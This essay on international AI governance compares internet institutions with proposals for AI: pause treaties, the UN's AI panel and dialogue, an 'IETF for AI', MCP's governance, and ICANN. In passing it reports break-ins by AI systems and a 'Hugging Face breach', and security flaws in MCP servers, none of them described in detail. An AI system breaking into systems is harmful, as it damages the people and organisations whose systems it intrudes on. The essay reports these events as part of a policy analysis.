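Take two rivals and some made-up numbers. Each year of a joint pause is worth 3 to each of them, and each year of racing is worth 1, because racing is dangerous. If one races while the other pauses, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0. A state that keeps a ten-year pause collects 30. A state that cheats from the start and is never caught collects 50. But if inspectors expose it after two years and the rival resumes work, it gets 5 for each of those two years and 1 for each of the other eight, which makes 18. Cheating from the start pays only if it stays hidden for more than five years. The threat to resume does the work of a world police force. (A fixed end date is a mistake,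 since a state that starts cheating near the end has little to lose.)

All of this assumes that both governments prefer a joint pause to a race and that a lead of a couple of years is not decisive. If a race is worth 4 a year to one of them, that government will race no matter how good the inspectors are. A government would accept neither assumption if it believed that "whoever wins AI, wins", the reason President Trump gave in September for rejecting calls for a slowdown, as Hendrix reports.

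Rival states have accepted each other's inspectors before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union opened missile bases to each other's inspectors and let them keep a permanent watch at the gates of a missile plant in each country. Mueller's doubt about inspection is therefore too absolute. However, the way the treaty ended supports his doubt. The United States concluded that Russia was violating it, could not make Russia comply, and withdrew in 2019. Missiles are also easier to count than computations, because a data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside much like one doing permitted work.

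Even some people who want to slow AI development doubt that a pause is possible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. His argument shows the distrust that Mueller predicted, even though Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause five months earlier.

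Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down alone would use up the lead before the work was done, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland would have the United States pause first, to gain time and show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

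That plan meets Mueller's objection about enforcement better than a permanent moratorium would, because it includes a response to failure. But it still requires a president willing to stop first. Mueller is right that no such agreement was within reach in late 2026, but he goes too far in treating this as permanent. The obstacle is what governments currently believe about the race, and a serious accident could change their minds. In the five American polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

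His argument is also weak against more modest bodies. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which manage risk through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. A state that reports an accident doesn't give its rivals the lead, so it has much less to gain by breaking the agreement.

### Is the UN irrelevant?

Mueller told Hendrix in May 2025 that the UN "is not relevant" to the arguments that matter in digital policy and never had been. He said it was trying to manufacture relevance with its AI initiatives. He said this would change if powerful states decided to use the UN to create a treaty or an institution that regulates digital technology, but he saw no sign of that. He also wondered whether the Internet Governance Forum was still the right place to discuss these questions, since it sits under the UN and has no regulatory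 leverage.

Three months later, the General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The Assembly appoints them, but they serve as individuals. They write an annual report and shorter briefs but may not prescribe policy. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it does not cover the militarisation that worries the IGP.

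Governments have unusually little control over the UN's AI panel. States help to choose the questions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and a full assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel needs no such approval. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The governments then failed to agree on detailed rules and left the panel to write its own. Four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies, which makes its independence from industry less certain.

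By late 2026 the panel had published a preliminary report and the brief on the Hugging Face breach. The report, released on 1 July, covers seven fields, from AI science to human rights (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In it, the panel warns policymakers that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, attended a Security Council meeting on AI in September.

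The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement. Governments and others meet there to discuss AI, but it cannot bind them. The first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Participants said little in their statements about a forum for keeping AI from endangering peace and security. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement. Participants came closest to agreeing on access to the technology.

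According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs finished their work with an 18-page summary in which protecting children also stood out as a common concern.

AEI's sceptical *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) predicted that the UN's consensus-seeking bodies would be too slow for AI, unable to enforce anything, and dependent on member states, above all the United States, for money. AEI and Mueller were plainly right about enforcement. But the panel has worked faster than AEI expected, producing a brief on the Hugging Face breach within months.

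Mueller's "not relevant" now seems too strong for the panel. Within about two weeks of the panel's brief, Tucker and colleagues were disputing its account of the year's most discussed AI accident, which suggests that the panel has some influence on the debate. But Mueller had regulatory leverage in mind, and the condition he set has not been met, because no powerful state has tried to regulate AI through either body.

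The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea. The co-chairs have to get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for a UN review of digital cooperation that September. Views still differ on what institutions AI governance should have, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If the co-chairs succeed, governments will have agreed on a non-binding list of priorities.

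## What do other internet governance scholars think AI can learn from the internet?

Many of Mueller's colleagues share his doubt that one global authority could govern AI, but some would accept rules for AI models that he rejects. Few are academic scholars like him. Konstantinos Komaitis was a university lecturer before spending almost ten years at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, and now writes on policy for think tanks. Vint Cerf and Geoff Huston are engineers, and Charles Mok and Sophia Bekele both founded companies. They mostly argue in opinion pieces and conference remarks, where they draw on long experience but rarely test their claims. The main research study is a 2026 comparison of two organisations that make technical standards.

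### Separate bodies for separate jobs

In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, Komaitis (2023) drew three lessons from the internet: no single group can answer all the questions, developing countries should take part from the beginning, and civil society needs a voice because it reminds governments and companies of people's rights. All three concern who should take part but leave open who decides. Mueller criticizes the word "multistakeholder" for the same omission.

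By 2026 Komaitis was writing more about how AI differs from the internet. *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that the early internet let people publish without permission and leave a service they disliked, whereas a few companies own the leading AI systems and users become dependent on them. Komaitis proposes, among other remedies, making AI services work with one another and funding public alternatives. Komaitis also puts the chance that AI will help democracy on balance at "effectively zero", which is very confident for an essay that relies on political philosophy and a few examples.

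On 21 September 2026, Finnish president Alexander Stubb, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and 20 other leaders responded to recent break-ins by AI systems with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 leaders, none of them from the United States or China, asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before releasing a model, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

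Komaitis replied in October that the testing, standards and incident reports were essential, but that the new institution "deserves more thought". Very few organisations outside the AI companies can examine a frontier model, so governments depend on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. Komaitis would build the expertise to examine models in many places and then connect it.

Komaitis wants the new AI safety institutes to grow the way internet security response teams did. In 1988 a student's self-replicating program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was chaotic. The CERT Coordination Center was founded afterwards, but it never became a global security authority. Other networks, industries and countries set up their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began helping them share information. Komaitis wants the AI institutes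 to use common methods, so that evaluators in Nairobi can compare their results with London's. An accreditation scheme would show which institutes can safely handle a frontier model. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes a similar case for several centres working in parallel.

Komaitis and Mueller both distrust a single centre of authority. But Mueller would regulate particular uses of AI, while Komaitis accepts compulsory tests of the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it. They also disagree about what AI is. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) complain that policymakers treat AI as another category of software, like cloud computing. They think AI agents are different because agents act for people, so a website dealing with an agent needs to know who sent it, what that person authorised it to do, and whether the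 permission still stands.

Mueller could answer that computer scientists have worked on permissions for decades. He is closer to Komaitis and Chowdhury on the risk itself, which they say comes mainly from people giving powerful systems too much authority and hardly at all from machines forming their own intentions. Their view is much like Mueller's warning against anthropomorphism.

The weak point in Komaitis's plan is access. Incident response teams cooperated because each wanted help with attacks. An AI company may gain nothing by letting a foreign institute examine an unreleased model, and an institute in Nairobi can't compel a company in California to allow it. Only a government with jurisdiction over the company can, which for most frontier developers means the US or Chinese government. A central institution would have the same problem. Komaitis's network could at least start without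 either government, by testing products on sale in its members' own countries and models that anyone can download.

The call has had little visible effect on institutions so far. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that, after a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the meeting had heeded the call. But according to her ministry, the main message was that AI should be human-centric and well governed and that countries should share its benefits more evenly. A government could agree with this and still oppose a new institution.

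### An "IETF for AI"

Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, draws a more technical lesson. In 2025 he and Mallik Tatipamula, an executive at the telecoms company Ericsson, published a blog post in Communications of the ACM, *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*. They argue that AI has no open body to write the standards that would let agents, models and tools from different companies work together. They propose an "IETF for AI" and neutral registries for shared resources such as the identifiers of models and agents.

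They would also divide AI into layers, as engineers did with the internet. One layer would hold data and models, another the agents that make decisions, and another the applications people use. With stable connections between the layers, a company could replace its model without rebuilding everything on top of it. The post argues by analogy and doesn't explain who would found the new body or pay for it. Mueller would have little reason to object, since the body would be a non-state institution that coordinates connections and doesn't license or restrict AI.

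Companies were already writing such standards. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that AI agents use to work with outside tools such as databases and email. A year later it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had just founded with OpenAI, Google and others as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compared the new foundation's charter and rules with the IETF's.

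At the IETF, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants chooses most of the leaders. People can qualify for the draw by attending three of the last five meetings. Leaders mostly serve two-year terms, and 20 qualified participants can petition to remove a leader. A second randomly chosen committee then decides by a three-quarters majority.

Eight companies have most of the power at the Agentic AI Foundation: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are its "platinum" members, and the charter allows no more than eight. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier of members shares a single seat on the board, and everyone else has none. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the original projects, and each can veto changes to the charter for the first three years.

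MCP also has its own leadership. Anyone may contribute, but two lead maintainers hold final authority for life, and only they may propose changes to the project's governance.

Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of abusing these powers, and they don't idealise the IETF, where the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Concentrated leadership might help MCP, because a few people can impose a security fix quickly. But if the leaders refuse to make a fix, nobody outside the leading companies can remove them. Cerf and Tatipamula were right that AI lacked a neutral body for standards, and the body it has since acquired is much less neutral than the IETF.

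MCP may also be hard to replace. Within about 15 months of its release, developers had set up some 70,000 servers that offer tools to agents. The internet took roughly two decades to reach about as many connected computers.

The same paper draws a practical lesson about security. The internet's early users were academics who trusted one another, and its designers left security for later. Engineers had a standard for encrypting web traffic by 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't encrypt by default. Encryption became more common after a non-profit gave away the necessary certificates, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own sites.

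MCP could follow the same path. Researchers tested MCP servers that control access and found that 96.6% had flaws in how they registered new programs. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software would pass unchecked commands to a computer's operating system. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes a trusted configuration, so each application's developers are responsible for safeguards. One proposed fix would have disrupted every existing server of that type, and the change becomes harder to make as more servers are added. Bucknall and colleagues show convincingly how a security deficit could build up in MCP, though they have not measured an overall deficit.

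AI developers may not need common standards as much as network operators did. An operator whose equipment can't exchange data with other networks has almost nothing to sell. A chatbot is useful even if it never communicates with a rival's chatbot, so AI companies have no comparable reason to agree on how they train models. Agents do need standards, because an agent becomes more valuable with every tool it can use. OpenAI adopted MCP, a competitor's protocol, within about four months of its release.

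However, this incentive only covers the connections. A company could ignore every proposed safety standard for its models and lose no tools or customers, as long as its agents used MCP correctly. An "IETF for AI" might therefore work well and still not affect the dangers that worry supporters of a pause.

The IETF has taken on part of this work. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), a digital identity consultant, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the organisation's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan notes that much of the discussion wasn't new, because engineers have argued about delegation, accountability and privacy for decades. AI makes the unsolved problems arise faster and on a larger scale. This is close to Mueller's own view. The IETF, an existing institution, was also able to take up an AI problem without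 a new mandate.

### Lessons from the UN's internet summit

Advocates of open participation look to the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process that created the IGF. Jason Pielemeier, Elonnai Hickok and Jhalak Kakkar drew lessons from the summit in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a week before the first UN dialogue on AI. Pielemeier and Hickok work for the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Kakkar works at a research centre in Delhi.

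They praise the summit for admitting civil society and companies, and for tying digital policy to development, which gave poorer countries a reason to take part. They also credit it with avoiding a global internet treaty and UN control of technical standards. Its failure was that little happened afterwards. They want the AI dialogue to use the IGF's existing network of national and regional meetings, obtain specific commitments from governments and companies, and publish their progress.

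This advice is sensible, but its parts conflict. Governments that disagreed about almost everything could join the summit's process because it bound them to so little, but that also meant nobody could make them act. Published commitments might embarrass a government that cares about its reputation, but they would probably have less effect on a company that expects to earn billions by breaking one.

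The dialogue disappointed some supporters of the multistakeholder approach. Komaitis (2026) wrote in *The Internet Had a North Star* that the dialogue confused consultation with collaboration, since governments made the decisions and everyone else gave advice. The United States and China attended but were reluctant to commit to anything.

A year earlier, people at the IGF had tried to work out which internet principles would suit AI. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) contains the transcript of their session that June. Luca Belli, one of the chairs, reminded the audience that at the previous year's forum Cerf had called the internet and AI "two different beasts". Belli said that the internet grew from open protocols, while AI is often proprietary, opaque and controlled by very few companies.

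Cerf, who was still working for Google and said he was no expert on AI, was more hopeful. He pointed out that users adapt a language model to their own needs each time they prompt it, so control is not entirely centralised. He also compared a chain of agents to the party game in which players pass on a whispered message until it becomes nonsense. Standard protocols could help agents understand one another. Cerf wanted users to be able to see where a model's information came from, and he supported stricter safety standards for risky uses such as medical diagnosis. Mueller would also apply the rules to uses like these.

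Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's internet steering committee, considered which of the committee's ten principles for the internet apply to AI. She thought that freedom, human rights, diversity and interoperability did. She thought that net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all traffic alike, did not, because an AI model is never neutral about its content. She also doubted that the principle protecting internet intermediaries from blame for what their users do should cover AI companies. Sandrine Elmi Hersi of ARCEP, the French telecoms regulator, thought that part of net neutrality could apply to AI. Because a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine offers hundreds of pages, ARCEP was studying whether a duty not to discriminate should cover how AI selects its sources.

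Two other participants were skeptical. William Drake warned against assuming that a technology needs international governance merely because it exists and causes problems, and suggested listing which properties of the internet matter for which uses of AI. Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would agree to limit themselves, and preferred to apply the existing rules for automated systems. The session ended with a plan to continue on mailing lists. Mueller's criticism that the IGF has no regulatory leverage applies to this session too, although the discussion did identify which principles transfer to AI and which don't.

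### Doubts about the internet's own institutions

Charles Mok founded an internet company, led ICANN's organisation for individual users in the Asia-Pacific region, and is now a research scholar at Stanford. In an early 2026 opinion piece for CircleID, *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he argues that internet governance came from a lucky combination of time, place and people. The internet was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over administration of the internet, and the engineers who had built it were ready to design something new. Internet governance also had a source of money, because ICANN collects fees on domain names and can use them to help people participate.

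In Mok's view, AI has none of this. Large companies and governments already control it, and the American and Chinese governments are racing each other. He still draws one lesson from the internet, that decisions should come from the bottom up and power should be shared, but he admits he doesn't know how to achieve this. Mok makes the beginning sound easier than it was, since ICANN's first board fought its own voters and the US government kept its oversight until 2016. That rather strengthens his argument, because if ICANN took 18 years to become independent in favourable conditions, a similar body for AI would probably take longer.

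Sophia Bekele thinks ICANN deserves less credit than this. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she bases her case on the Independent Review Process, in which arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its bylaws. Applicants for new domains have started more than a dozen of these reviews since 2012. By her account, even the winners often got nothing. One company won its review and recovered $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied it the domains .inc, .llc and .llp.

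Bekele was involved in this history herself, because her organisation, DotConnectAfrica, applied to run .africa. It won a review in 2015, when the arbitrators found that ICANN's board had violated the bylaws. It then sued ICANN in California and lost because its lawyers had told the arbitrators that it could not go to court. Under the doctrine of judicial estoppel, a party that has succeeded with one position cannot later take the opposite one. Bekele alleges that ICANN's staff behaved improperly and says that the evidence never reached a trial.

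Her stake in the dispute is a reason to be cautious about those allegations, but her point about remedies doesn't depend on them. A ruling that a board broke its rules does little for an applicant who wanted a domain. The .africa ruling also came before ICANN rewrote its bylaws for the end of US oversight, so it is weaker evidence about ICANN today.

Bekele argued that ICANN is a poor model for AI, and Mok answered that he had never proposed it as one. She then quoted his 2024 post calling ICANN a "potential model", but accepted that he might have changed his mind. They now agree on the main point. But Bekele, unlike Mueller, would welcome a powerful new institution for AI if it could investigate misconduct and developing countries helped write its rules.

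Geoff Huston raises a more basic question, whether multistakeholder governance still works for the internet. Huston is chief scientist of APNIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, but writes in a personal capacity. In the column *Internet Governance*, which does not discuss AI, Huston (2025) argues that governments left the internet to private companies because they were promised shared prosperity, but a few large American companies took most of the gains. Other countries no longer trust the US government, which had led the coalition that kept the internet out of the ITU's control. Huston expects these countries to turn to the UN and the World Trade Organization, and asks what would happen if a US president ordered American companies to cut off another country's digital services.

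About a year later the US government ordered an American company to cut foreigners off from two AI models, so the fear was reasonable. The prediction about institutions has been less accurate, since governments have made the IGF permanent, although doing so required little of them. Mueller had noticed the same drift towards state control in his keynote *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (Internet Governance Project, 2024), when the US communications regulator was claiming authority over how networks route traffic and the European Commission wanted to regulate domain names. If Huston is right, governments are already abandoning the internet arrangements that people recommend for AI.

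### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference between the internet and AI is that the domain name system needs a single list, while companies can build competing AI models without causing problems. Mok observes that people once wanted "one world, one Internet", but hardly anyone wants one AI. Most governments would like more suppliers, and many see an AI of their own as protection for their language and culture. Komaitis argues that governments that quarrelled over censorship still wanted their networks to connect, but they don't agree on whether to speed AI up, restrain it or spread it more widely.

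A website can't hold an AI agent's owner responsible without knowing which agent it is dealing with. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf joined a project in July 2026 to build a lasting identity system for agents. But unique identifiers don't require another ICANN. Since November 2025, MCP's preferred way to identify a program has been the web address of a document that describes it, and the domain name system already ensures that the address is unique. The harder task is deciding who will vouch for an agent, a role that several competing organisations could fill. A registry would gain real power only if most websites turned away unregistered agents, and even then it wouldn't stop an agent that breaks in.

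Ownership is the other large difference. The US Defense Department paid for much of the early internet's development, and no company owned the resulting protocols. Anyone could read an IETF standard and build equipment that followed it. A frontier developer owns its model, usually keeps the details secret and decides which outsiders may examine it. Open-weight models are more accessible, but Mok warns against confusing them with open standards, because someone who downloads a model has no say in the next version. The IETF could begin with engineers who wanted to share their work, whereas a body that oversees frontier AI would first have to obtain information that developers are free to withhold.
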